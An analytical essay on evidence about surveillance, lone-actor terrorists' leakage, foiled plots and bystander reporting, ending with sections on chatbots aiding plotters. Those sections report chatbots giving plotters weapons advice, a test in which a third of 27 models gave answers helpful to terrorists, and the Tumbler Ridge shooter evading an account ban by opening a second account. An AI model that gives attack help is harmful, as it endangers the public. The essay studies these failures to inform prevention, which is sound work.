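Rachel Brand, one of the board's two dissenters, argued that a preventive program should be judged over a longer period, because it might prove useful only when a major plot was under way and analysts had to search several companies' records at once. The other dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the majority had undervalued more ordinary help, such as ruling out an American connection so that investigators could focus elsewhere. Both still supported dropping the third hop, and Brand expected no loss of operational value.

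The majority replied that the program had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010. Three misses alone are weak evidence against the program. A program with a one in five chance of exposing any given plot would miss three in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A better reason for doubt is that the FBI nearly always already had the information the records provided, or could have got it with a targeted request.

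Officials also argued that the program could have prevented the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from, which it could have found out from a database of American phone records. The board answered that the NSA knew the Yemeni number and the government could have asked phone companies for records of any calls to or from it. This seems right, so the example supports targeted contact mapping much more than bulk collection.

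A British review was more favorable. In 2016 the opposition and civil liberties groups, including Liberty (2016), pressed the government to examine the surveillance powers in a new bill. It appointed David Anderson, a barrister who was then the official reviewer of the country's terrorism laws, to review four powers: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records of them, hacking into equipment, and holding large sets of personal data. Just Security's *The UK Snooper's Charter and the Anderson Report on Bulk Powers* notes that much of the data collected under all four has nothing to do with current targets. The power to acquire communications records is the closest to Section 215.

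In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined only the operational case for the powers, including whether other methods could have worked as well. He had two months and, according to the UK government (2016), unfettered access to the agencies' most sensitive information. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Report of Bulk Powers Review published* (2016), he found a proven case for three of the powers and a "distinct (but not yet proven)" case for bulk hacking. Theresa May, the prime minister, went further, saying the powers were often the only means of protecting the public from the most serious threats.

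The British and American reviews disagree about the value of bulk phone records, but less than it seems. PCLOB also found that the records had been of some use, but it weighed that use against the privacy of nearly everyone in the country, which Anderson was not asked to do. Anderson's review also covered the interception of communications, and American reviewers thought much better of Section 702, which allows the collection of their content, than of Section 215. A power can also be valuable against terrorist cells or foreign spies but of little use against someone who plans alone.

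### Did pressure on groups produce more lone attackers?

These reviews covered only recorded contributions, so they could not count people who gave up a plot because they thought the authorities might be listening. Section 215 itself can't have deterred many people before June 2013, because the public did not know about it, although plotters may have avoided phones anyway. The program may also have had secret successes, but the board had access to classified files, and the government had strong reason to show it the best cases.

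More troubling, surveillance of groups may have pushed some attackers into working alone. The growing share of lone attacks doesn't prove this, because stopping more groups would raise that share even if nobody changed plans. Suppose that 50 groups and 50 individuals plan attacks every year, and the police stop ten of each. Lone attackers then carry out 40 of the 80 completed attacks, or 50 percent. If the police instead stop 40 groups and still stop ten individuals, lone attackers carry out 40 of the 50 completed attacks, or 80 percent, although the number of lone attacks is the same.

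A rise in the number of lone attacks, like the one Craciunas and Muro found in Europe, is better evidence, but the spread of online propaganda could also explain it. A proper test would compare countries with similar exposure to propaganda where pressure on groups increased at different times.

The most direct evidence is that Louis Beam and, later, al-Qaeda's leaders evidently changed their advice to followers under pressure from the authorities. No one knows how many attackers acted alone because of that advice, and some, like Breivik, had other reasons.

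If pressure on groups did have this effect, bulk phone records probably contributed little to it. In New America's data, informants prompted the investigations of 36 people, while phone records collected under Section 215 prompted those of only four. Informants were also a large part of why Beam's movement had become so wary of organizations.

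## Offender databases: how alone lone attackers are

New America's figures on tips cover members of groups as well as people acting alone. Researchers have built databases of past cases to learn how often anyone notices a lone attacker in time. They gather what journalists, courts and police found out about each attacker and answer the same questions about each one, such as whether the attacker had extremist friends, practiced shooting or told anyone about the plan.

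Much of this work is about leakage, which means revealing to someone else, on purpose or not, that one intends to do harm. Some researchers also count people who only voiced extreme views, so leakage figures from different studies may measure different things.

### How much other people knew

Many later studies build on *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), which examined 119 people who carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. It found no common profile, and many of the 119, but not all, were socially isolated. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) summarizes the figures on what other people knew. In 79 percent of cases, others knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64 percent, family and friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 percent, somebody knew details of the preparations.

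Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied fewer people in more depth, coding 198 variables for 55 lone actors in Europe and North America. Of these, 86 percent had voiced their radical convictions to relatives, friends, colleagues or strangers online. Fewer, 58 percent, gave others the impression that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent. About a third said they wanted to carry out some unspecified attack, and 26 percent revealed specific intentions, such as a plan to kill a particular person.

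Most of the 55 were careless in other ways too. Only 26 percent took steps to keep the plot secret, and most of those who had weapons or explosives kept them at home. On average, the 55 began to voice their convictions and intentions years before the attack, usually before they started preparing for it.

Ellis and Pantucci found a much lower figure in *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Policy Paper 4* (2016). In their study, 46 percent of the attackers and plotters had given anyone a sign of extreme views or an intention to act. The data came from 120 European cases that RUSI, a British defense think tank, had compiled with three partner institutes.

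The US Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* (2019), a study by FBI behavioral analysts, covers 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. In 25 percent of them, at least one other person learned of the attacker's research, planning or preparation, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), a summary for American water utilities. Bystanders had expressed concern about the attacker's behavior in every case, and 96 percent of the attackers had produced writings or videos for others to see. These last two figures are less impressive than they sound, because the concern need not have been about violence, and a manifesto posted minutes before an attack would presumably count among the writings.

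Rose and Morrison also compiled their own set of cases from court records on 31 people convicted in the United States over IS-inspired attacks and plots between 2014 and 2019. They found some form of leakage in 26 of the 31 (84 percent).

| Study | People | Includes stopped plots | Others knew of extreme views | Others knew of an intention to attack | Others knew details of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
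| Gill and colleagues | 119 | Yes | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 | Yes | 86% | about 33% | 26% |
| Rose and Morrison | 31 | Yes | 74% | 81% | 65% |
| Ellis and Pantucci | 120 | Yes | 46% (views or intention) | | |
| FBI | 52 | No | | | 25% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because each team worded its questions differently.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Differences in definition explain part of the variation between studies. Far more attackers voice an ideology than reveal a plan, as Schuurman and colleagues found within a single sample. But the FBI got 25 percent and Gill and colleagues got 58 percent when they asked almost the same question about preparations. Ellis and Pantucci got one of the lowest figures despite using one of the broadest definitions.

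Another reason is that four of the five databases include stopped plots. The exception is the FBI's, which includes only offenders who had committed an attack in the United States, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The others also include people the police arrested beforehand, often because somebody had heard about the plan. Rose and Morrison's 31 cases suggest that this effect can be large. Two of the five people who began an attack had leaked, compared with 24 of the 26 (92 percent) who never got that far.

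Stopped plots probably can't explain the whole gap between 25 and 58 percent, though. Even if somebody knew about the preparations for every stopped plot in Gill and colleagues' database, and for 25 percent of the attacks that went ahead, stopped plots would have to make up 44 percent of the cases to bring the average up to 58 percent (0.56 × 25 + 0.44 × 100 = 58). Most of the 55 people Schuurman and colleagues studied came from the same database, and the police had arrested only 26 percent of them before they could attack.

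The choice of cases also affects these figures. Schuurman and colleagues ranked Gill's 119 cases by how much information existed on planning and preparation, kept the 43 best documented, and added 12 others. This suits a study that needs detail, but attackers who told nobody anything are less likely to be well documented. The overlap in cases also means that the two studies do not independently confirm each other. The European database may instead undercount leakage, because it includes obscure cases that got little press coverage, and journalists may not have asked whether the attacker had said anything beforehand. The true share of attackers who voiced extreme views could well lie between 46 and 86 percent.

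Both studies also count some people who did not act alone. Gill and colleagues included isolated pairs, in which each person knows what the other is preparing. Only 12 of Rose and Morrison's 31 people acted entirely alone, while ten belonged to pairs and nine to trios.

The effect of the sources is harder to judge. The FBI drew on its own case files and police reports as well as academic research and the press, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Most of the other researchers relied heavily on published material. Investigators with access to files may find a confidant whom journalists missed, but they may also reject a neighbor's claim to have known all along.

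Some of the confusion arises when later writers repeat the figures. *Behavior Associations in Lone Actor Terrorists* (Altay, Baykal-Gürsoy and Hemmer, 2020) cites Schuurman and colleagues for the finding that 86 percent of lone actors communicated "attack-related ideas". That figure is for those who communicated their convictions. Only 26 percent gave away specific intentions, which would be much more useful to the police.

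### What attackers reveal, and to whom

Rose and Morrison separated leakage into three kinds: support for IS or for earlier attacks, an intention to commit violence, and details of a plan. The attackers and plotters mostly expressed support in writing and in public, often on Facebook. They tended to share intentions and details by word of mouth, with people they thought were fellow IS sympathizers. Of those who leaked support, 78 percent did so online, compared with 35 percent of those who leaked details of a plan.

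Of the 26 people who leaked, 21 told supposed sympathizers something, 17 told the public and only ten told family or friends. Some of the supposed sympathizers were partners in the plot, and Rose and Morrison ask whether talking to a partner is leakage or planning. Others worked for the FBI. Twenty-two of the leakers had dealings with undercover agents, while none of the five people who kept quiet did.

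That contrast could have two causes. Praising IS on Facebook may attract an undercover agent, and the agent may then draw out much more than the person would otherwise have said. In one case a man told an FBI source that he wanted to shoot up a Hindu temple, and the source asked when he was thinking of doing it. Rose and Morrison point out that 22 of the 31 would still count as leakers even without anything they said to agents and supposed sympathizers. But public posts mostly expressed support, so this does not mean that 22 people revealed a plan to someone who might have reported it.

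Their sample also leaves out attackers who died, since it includes only people who were convicted. This excludes many of the attackers who killed someone, which may partly explain why so few of the 31 began an attack.

In Europe, the audience for leakage varied with ideology. Ellis and Pantucci found that religiously inspired attackers directed 45 percent of their leakage at friends or family, compared with 18 percent for right-wing attackers, who were more likely to post online. One right-wing attacker told readers of a neo-Nazi forum to watch television on Sunday because he would be the star. Friends and relatives of religiously inspired attackers also had more to notice. Half of those attackers visibly changed their behavior beforehand, for instance by adopting new clothes or making new friends, compared with 15 percent of right-wing attackers.

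Leaving aside people identified during or just after an attack, 88 percent of the interventions against religiously inspired plotters came from intelligence work. Of the right-wing plotters, 40 percent came to light partly by chance. The police arrested one for urinating on a train platform and then discovered what he had been preparing. Ellis and Pantucci think the security services were watching Islamist extremists much more closely. If so, intelligence work can find plotters who act alone when the services are already watching the circles they move in.

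### The dispute over the "lone wolf"

In *End of the Lone Wolf*, Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017) argued from findings like these that researchers should consider abandoning the "lone wolf" category. Their reasons were that most lone actors depend on other people for motivation and sometimes for practical help, and that most are neither stealthy nor especially capable.

Of the people in the 55 cases, 62 percent had contacts with radicals, extremists or terrorists, 31 percent had belonged to a radical or extremist group at some point, and 29 percent had help with their preparations, such as advice on weapons. Many had not set out to act alone. Brunon Kwiecien, whom the Polish authorities arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament, seems to have gone ahead alone only after failing to recruit anyone. Others lacked the social skills to fit into a group, or thought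 too little of its members to stay.

*End of the Lone Wolf* treats Breivik and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" who killed three people over 17 years, as exceptions that have shaped how people picture the typical lone attacker. It suggests placing attackers on a continuum from truly alone to fully part of a group, much like the scales Borum, Fein and Vossekuil proposed. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (2022) similarly sorts attackers by, among other things, how much they leaked and whether they were lone, associated or connected. It finds that terrorists and mass murderers share many profiles.

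There are strong reasons to drop the word "wolf", but weaker ones to drop the category of lone attackers. Some of the evidence against the category shows only that some attackers were misclassified. *End of the Lone Wolf* cites Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, as a supposed lone attacker who had help. Terry Nichols helped him acquire and build the explosives, so McVeigh was never a lone actor under a strict definition. Excluding such cases makes the category smaller, but it can still be useful.

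The argument also fails to distinguish ties that spread an ideology from ties used to plan an attack. A person can pick up an ideology from friends and still plan an attack without them. Someone outside pressed or guided the attacker to act in only two of the 55 cases. Investigators would learn far more from a partner's messages about the plan than from contact with a radical friend, but most of the 55 attackers seem to have had no such partner.

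Schuurman has since found the lone-actor category useful. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 45 lone terrorists with 58 who acted in groups. The lone terrorists had less criminal history and less experience of nonviolent activism, were more isolated, and tended to radicalize later in life. Schuurman and Carthy still stress that most lone actors have ties to a wider movement, but they insist on excluding pairs and trios because counting these as lone blurs the difference they wanted to study.

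### How an attacker can leak and still be hard to catch

In 2025, CNA repeated the more traditional view that lone attackers are harder to catch than members of groups because they leave a limited footprint, although these studies might suggest that they are easy to find. ProtectUK's *Self-Initiated Terrorists (S-ITs)* (2025), a briefing for the public and businesses from British counterterrorism police, calls such attackers difficult to detect but also "rarely truly alone", and says that someone will probably know of their intentions, beliefs or grievances.

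Both can be right, because the people who hear an attacker's warning are usually not investigators. If a man tells his sister over dinner that he wants to kill someone, phone records won't show it. Among the 55 cases, the attackers who expressed a specific desire to cause harm did so offline 71 percent of the time. The authorities would usually have learned of these statements only if the listener came forward, and many listeners may not.

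The claim that lone attackers are "harder to catch" compares them with groups, so it can be true even if lone attackers often leak their plans. Schuurman and colleagues cite a study of 476 terrorist incidents in the United States in which groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors. Groups also have more people who might talk. Suppose each plotter has a 25 percent chance of letting an outsider learn of the plan, in line with the FBI's figure. If these chances are independent, a group of four has a 68 percent chance that at least one member will do so (1 − 0.75^4). At Gill's 58 percent, the group's chance is 97 percent. Real groups may leak less than this because members warn each other to keep quiet or can confide in each other. But working alone probably reduces the risk from careless talk as well as from surveillance.

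Data on outcomes do not settle whether lone attackers are harder to stop. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) compared 143 people sentenced between 1983 and 2021. It used reports by specialists who had assessed each offender's risk, a much better source than the press. According to Nottingham Trent University's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (2024), 30 percent of the 44 lone attackers completed their plans, compared with 40 percent of the 20 who acted in pairs and 41 percent of the 79 who acted in groups. The police and security services had stopped most plots in all three categories. The lone attackers were also more likely to signal their intentions online, which the university suggests may make them easier to detect.

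This seems to contradict Vision of Humanity's finding that lone attackers succeed more often than groups. The difference may arise partly because the British sample includes only convicted people, so it misses attackers who died in the act. The samples are also small. The 30 percent figure represents 13 of 44 people, and a gap between 30 and 41 percent could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The study gives little support to the idea that lone attackers succeed more often, but it can't show that they succeed less often either.

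About half of the 55 lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues came into contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, often over an unrelated crime, and 27 percent were under suspicion of involvement in terrorism at the time. For that 27 percent, the difficulty was judging how dangerous a known person was, and a map of contacts or another tip would not necessarily settle that.

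The averages also give every attacker equal weight, whether the attack killed nobody or 77 people. Schuurman and colleagues accept that attackers who guard their plans, such as Breivik and Kaczynski, are among the most dangerous and may be the hardest to find. A defense that relies on leakage could therefore stop most lone attackers and still miss some of the deadliest.

### The limits of looking back

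Everyone who codes these cases knows how they ended. A remark such as "you'll hear about me one day" means little from a bored teenager, but it looks like a warning once the speaker has killed someone. Relatives and colleagues also know the outcome when journalists interview them after an attack, and they search their memories for signs. In the study of 55 attackers, one researcher made all the coding decisions, and nobody formally tested whether a second coder would have agreed. Coders would be less influenced by hindsight if they judged remarks without knowing which speakers went on to attack.

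The timing of leakage is less certain than it looks. When a source gave only a rough period, such as six to 12 months before the attack, Schuurman and colleagues used the earliest likely date, which makes the warning time appear longer. They describe their timeline as suggestive, and the finding that attackers leak years in advance is best treated as suggestive too. Some of this early leakage was also attackers voicing their convictions, which would seldom give the police grounds to act.

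Missing information affects some findings much more than others. Coders recorded that 86 percent of attackers voiced their convictions and had no information on another 7 percent, so the true share in that sample is between 86 and 93 percent if the rest of the coding is right. The finding that few attackers tried to keep their plots secret is less certain. Coders recorded secrecy measures in 26 percent of cases and had no information in 18 percent, so the share could be as high as 44 percent. Even the cases coded "no" are doubtful, because journalists may have nothing to report when an attacker hides a plot successfully.

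A more basic limitation is that the databases contain hardly anyone who said similar things and never attacked. In the earlier example of a country with 50 million adults, 50 are planning an attack. If 86 percent of the planners voice extreme convictions, 43 of them do. If one in a thousand of the other adults voices similar convictions, that adds about 50,000 people, so only about one in 1,160 of those who voice them is planning an attack. Looking for specific threats would probably narrow the field a great deal, but if only 26 percent of planners make them, it would miss 37 of the 50.

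The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a study that includes only attackers cannot supply the real one. Some researchers have started to collect comparison groups. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 people from the general population. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, military experience or a diagnosed mental disorder, and less likely to have children. These differences may help to explain who becomes a terrorist, but they are of little use to a police officer deciding which people who make threats are dangerous.

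Schuurman and Carthy compared lone and group terrorists using a dataset of 103 terrorists and 103 extremists who never took part in terrorist violence. Like Sageman's study, the dataset therefore allows a more useful comparison, between extremists who attack and those who don't. But the researchers chose equal numbers of each, whereas in reality extremists who never attack vastly outnumber those who do. Finding out how many people make threats and what becomes of them would still require records that begin with the threat or the report instead of the attack.

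## Plot records and surveys: who notices, who reports, what gets stopped

Plot records show how often lone plotters succeed and who stops the others. Surveys and interviews help explain why so many people who notice a plot never report it.

### How often lone plotters succeed

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, including only those meant to kill people or wreck critical infrastructure. Of these, 68 (79 percent) were foiled. The plotters carried out the other 18, which include attempts that failed at the last moment.

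| Plotters | Plots | Carried out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| Small group | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Large group or movement | 25 | 5 | 20% |

Groups as a whole carried out 16 percent of their plots, so lone plotters succeeded nearly twice as often. With only 18 completed attacks, the gap could easily be due to chance. Among people convicted in England and Wales the gap was reversed, although that sample left out attackers who died.

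The American result also depends heavily on which attacks count. Strom and colleagues found more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. The study excluded these attacks because the attackers were not trying to kill anyone and little information was available. If all 135 counted as group plots, groups would have carried out 77 percent of their plots (143 of 186), a far higher share than lone plotters did. Leaving out arson and vandalism makes sense in a study of deadly terrorism, but the police also gave those crimes a lower priority, and how often plotters succeed depends partly on how hard the authorities try to stop them.

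### Who stops plots

In 20 of the 68 foiled plots, the first clue came from a member of the public. Federal law enforcement supplied it in another 20, state or local police in 15, and intelligence work in 13. Police came across 12 of the plots while investigating something else, such as a robbery or a parole violation.

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers a larger set of 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans from 1987 to October 2010. Law enforcement, intelligence agencies or other outsiders thwarted 128 of these, including 89 planned or targeted mainly inside the United States. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped to stop 66 of the 89 (74 percent), and intercepted communications helped to stop 11 (12 percent). Informants and tips mattered less abroad, where they helped to stop 14 of 39 thwarted plots, while foreign intelligence and military operations helped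 to stop 22.

Dahl uses these figures to argue against the popular explanation that intelligence fails because agencies don't "connect the dots" between pieces of information they already hold. In most of the foiled plots, the authorities had precise information about what particular people were planning, usually from someone close to the plot. Strom and colleagues similarly found only three plots in which links to other investigations or intelligence files triggered the full investigation.

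Links between people can still be useful. About a quarter of the first clues in the foiled plots Strom studied came from ties to known terrorists or from earlier terrorist activity. Neither study reports how many of those plotters were working alone.

Dahl also acknowledges a weakness in studying only failed plots. If informants and tips turn up just as often in attacks that succeed, their presence in failed plots is weak evidence of how well they work. Strom and colleagues found that 7 of the 18 completed attacks they studied had produced a clue that might have stopped them. In some of these cases an agency had the clue and did not follow it up, so a tip, though often necessary to stop a plot, is far from sufficient.

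### Plots that leave no record

The plotters themselves are known to have called off only 9 of Dahl's 176 plots. The real number must be higher, because someone who gives up a plan has no reason to tell anyone. Strom and colleagues agree that their data probably undercount such plots.

Abandoned plots could explain the whole difference between lone plotters and groups in the share of plots carried out. When a group gives up, several people know about the plot and one of them may later talk to the police or a journalist, whereas a lone plotter may have told nobody. If Strom and colleagues missed 28 people who planned an attack alone and then dropped the idea, but missed no groups, then lone plotters carried out 10 of 63 plots, or 16 percent, the same as groups.

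The records also contain plots that might never have become attacks. Dahl quotes the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, who says that terrorists talk about many operations, partly as fantasy. One of Dahl's main case studies is the Lackawanna Six, men from near Buffalo, New York, who attended an al-Qaeda training camp in 2001. The FBI arrested them in 2002 but found no firm evidence that they intended an attack. Counting such cases overstates the authorities' success. Records that leave out abandoned plots also make terrorists look more determined than they were.

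### How long lone plotters stay free

*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) measured the time between a terrorist's first known preparation and arrest. It used federal cases against 314 people, linked to 264 completed or prevented incidents since 1980. On average, group members stayed free for 370 days and lone actors for more than 1,900.

This large difference probably comes from people who attacked repeatedly. Lone actors were about 6 percent of the 314, or roughly 19 people, and they were responsible for 65 incidents, an average of more than three each. One person who evades capture for 17 years, as Ted Kaczynski did, adds over 300 days to the average of a group that small. Lone actors and groups spent about the same time planning each incident. The 1,900-day figure is therefore poor evidence that the police have five years to find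 someone before a first attack.

Lone actors left less for investigators to find. Smith and colleagues recorded 2.5 preparatory acts per incident for lone actors and 8.4 for groups. Many of the groups' acts were meetings, which an informant can attend. The real gap may be smaller, though, because investigators often learn about preparations from accomplices, and a lone attacker has none to describe what happened in private.

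### Stings: supplying the missing contact

In a sting, an informant or undercover officer poses as a fellow extremist or a weapons dealer. This gives a lone plotter who is looking for help a contact they would otherwise lack, and that contact reports to the police. Twelve of the 68 foiled plots in Strom's data were discovered when a would-be attacker approached an informant or undercover agent.

Informants often come in after a tip. In January 2006 a group of men took a video to a New Jersey electronics store to have it copied to DVD. An employee saw the men on the video chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles. He talked it over with his family that night and called the police the next day. The FBI then hired an informant to befriend the men, and later added a second to check on the first. The first informant recorded more than 100 hours of conversation, as Dahl recounts. The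 FBI arrested six men in May 2007, after two of them tried to buy assault rifles in the informant's apartment. A jury convicted five of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base.

Defendants in such cases often claim entrapment, meaning that the government talked them into a crime they were not already disposed to commit. In the Fort Dix case, a typical dispute, one informant was reportedly a convicted felon and the other had boasted of wanting to kill. American courts ask whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime, so a conviction doesn't settle the question researchers need answered, which is whether the person would have attacked without an informant.

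Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij criticize FBI stings in their 2017 book *The Age of Lone Wolf Terrorism*. In their data, the people caught in stings lacked the personal characteristics that lone attackers commonly show as they radicalize. In a review of the book, Joshua Sinai replied that stings had been effective in preventing terrorism.

Hamm and Spaaij's finding has two possible explanations. Stings may catch people who would never have managed an attack without help, or they may catch dangerous people who want company, which the lone attackers in the comparison didn't need. Either way, stings probably do little against a capable plotter who wants no help.

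Stings can also inflate the share of plots counted as foiled. If none of the 12 people or groups who approached an informant or agent would ever have attacked, excluding them lowers the foiled share in Strom's data only from 79 to 76 percent. But if all 12 were lone plotters, excluding them raises the share of lone plots carried out from 29 to 43 percent (10 of 23). The count of 12 is a minimum because it leaves out cases like Fort Dix, where the informant arrived after the first clue.

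### What bystanders do with what they know

Leakage is common in offender databases, but it helps only if someone passes the information on. The FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) looked at 150 cases of Sunni violent extremists that had gone through the courts. Seldon reports in *Top 5 Tips From the FBI* (HSToday) that at least one bystander noticed warning signs in 75 percent of the cases, and that in more than half of those the bystanders took no action. So bystanders noticed and acted in fewer than 38 percent of the cases. The true share could be lower, since a report to the police makes a case more likely to end in court.

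Family members made up 41 percent of the bystanders and tended to see the early signs of radicalization. Peers made up 39 percent and were more likely to see attempts to mobilize or recruit. Strangers, who had less information, made up only 5 percent but were the most likely to report what they saw.

People say they would report more often than this. In one survey, more than 75 percent of participants said they would call the police about someone "talking about planting explosives". But the question did not concern a close friend or relative, and talk of explosives is a much clearer sign than the change of mood a parent might notice in a son.

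Seldon also repeats the claim that people whose concerning behavior went unreported were 16 times more likely to become active shooters than those whose behavior was reported. An FBI pamphlet makes a similar claim without the number and suggests that people may take a bystander's silence as permission.

The 150 court cases alone could not produce such a figure, because estimating it requires a comparison with people who worried those around them but never attacked. Researchers usually hear about such people because somebody reported them, and that alone could produce a large figure even if reporting had never prevented an attack. Suppose researchers compare 100 active shooters with 100 people who caused concern but did not attack. Bystanders had reported 41 of the shooters, the rate in an FBI study summarized by School Transportation News, and 92 of the others. The shooters' odds of having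 gone unreported are then 59 to 41, about 16 times the others' odds of 8 to 92.

Reporting may still prevent many attacks, but the figure of 16 does not mean that calling the police cuts the danger to a sixteenth. The evidence for the "permission" theory is also weak if it rests on the same comparison. The 41 percent figure is sobering because in those cases somebody told the police and the shooter still attacked.

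### Why people who notice stay silent

People who don't report worrying behavior may still care about it. In the FBI's active-shooter cases, the most common response to such behavior was to talk to the person directly, which somebody did in 83 percent of cases. Borum and Rowe (2025) write in *The Importance of Bystanders in Threat Assessment and Management* that bystanders are often the best source of intelligence before an attack. CREST, a British research center on security threats, cites their work in an article on why that intelligence so often leads to nothing. One important reason is that bystanders expect the authorities to be unreceptive or unhelpful. People the article calls "bystanders of bystanders" also influence the decision to report. For example, a friend whom a worried mother asks for advice may encourage her to come forward or talk her out of it.

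Some of this pessimism is justified. Before a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023, bystanders had reported their concerns to law enforcement at least twice.

*Enhancing Bystander Reporting To Prevent Terrorism* (2024), a guide for first responders from NCTC, DHS and the FBI, lists other reasons people don't report. They fear getting someone they love arrested, looking like alarmists, or slandering an innocent person. Some don't realize that what they saw matters or don't know where to report it.

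CNA's *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) summarizes research by Sara Thompson, Michele Grossman and Paul Thomas on "intimate bystanders" in Canada, people close to someone who may be turning to violence. Grossman had earlier led a study in Australia that included interviews with 16 members of Muslim communities. Their main motive for reporting a loved one was concern for that person. They saw going to the authorities as a last resort, after other ways of reaching the person had failed, and the only way to report that they knew of was the national security hotline. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but a hotline built for reporting terrorists does not suit a parent who wants help for a child.

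A relative's reluctance to report can also be rational. If, say, one in 1,000 young men who start praising terrorists at home will attack someone, a mother who reports her son will be wrong about the danger 999 times out of 1,000. With each false alarm, she may bring the police into her son's life and lose his trust. Society may still want her to call because the rare attack is so terrible, but she suffers most of the harm from a mistaken report.

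This is the best argument for offering families something other than arrest. The American guide recommends anonymous reporting, contacts such as religious leaders, and threat assessment programs that work with partners outside law enforcement. These steps should make it easier to report someone, though perhaps not for everyone. In another study, participants said fear of repercussions would also make people reluctant to approach religious officials or their own relatives. None of this research shows how many attacks such programs prevent.

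Bystanders may also have less to notice now. An FBI analyst quoted by Police1 said at a police chiefs' conference that easily obtained weapons and encrypted communications were leaving bystanders and police with fewer and fewer opportunities.

### Chatbots as advisers and witnesses

Someone planning an attack alone might once have had to get technical or tactical advice from another extremist, who could have been an informant. A chatbot can now answer some of the same questions. But if a company runs the chatbot, it receives the questions and may keep the conversation and check it for threats.

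*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, an October 2026 review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It analyzes twelve violent plots in which chatbots supported the plotters. It also describes a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

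Companies try to make their models refuse such requests, with mixed results. The ICCT cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which a third of 27 AI models gave answers the testers judged helpful to terrorists.

A dozen plots cannot show that chatbots have made lone attackers more common or more capable. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some plotters would use them even if chatbots didn't help them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what the plotters could have found through an ordinary search, and how many people asked chatbots similar questions and did nothing. Chatbot companies have much of the data needed to estimate the second.

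### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI's abuse detection systems had identified her ChatGPT account and that the company banned it in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

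OpenAI had not told the police. It confirmed to Canadian media, including CP24 (2026), that staff had considered doing so but decided that the conversations did not warrant it. The company's threshold, as quoted by Seek Your Sounds, was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm that has publicly pressed OpenAI over the case, so it is a partisan source. If its report is accurate, some of the employees who read the conversations saw the danger at the time.

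She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name, according to CP24 (2026). In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered new allegations that the chatbot had given her advice about weapons and engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. Closing an account without telling anyone can mean that the company loses sight of the person and nobody else starts to watch.

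British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province asserts that a single phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). That claim is fair, since a call in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act. It is much harder to say that a call would have prevented the attack, because officers would have had to take the tip seriously, find a lawful way to intervene, and keep up their interest for most of a year.

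### Reporting rules and the objections to them

OpenAI soon changed its practice. In February it wrote to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, describing "immediate steps", and said police would have learned of the account had they been in place earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

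A company can change its own rules at any time, which is a reason to want a legal duty. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The effect of such an amendment would depend on what companies had to report and when.

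False alarms are the main practical objection. OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because an unexpected visit from the police can be distressing, especially for a young person. People write about violence to chatbots for many harmless reasons, such as working on a crime novel or describing thoughts that frighten them.

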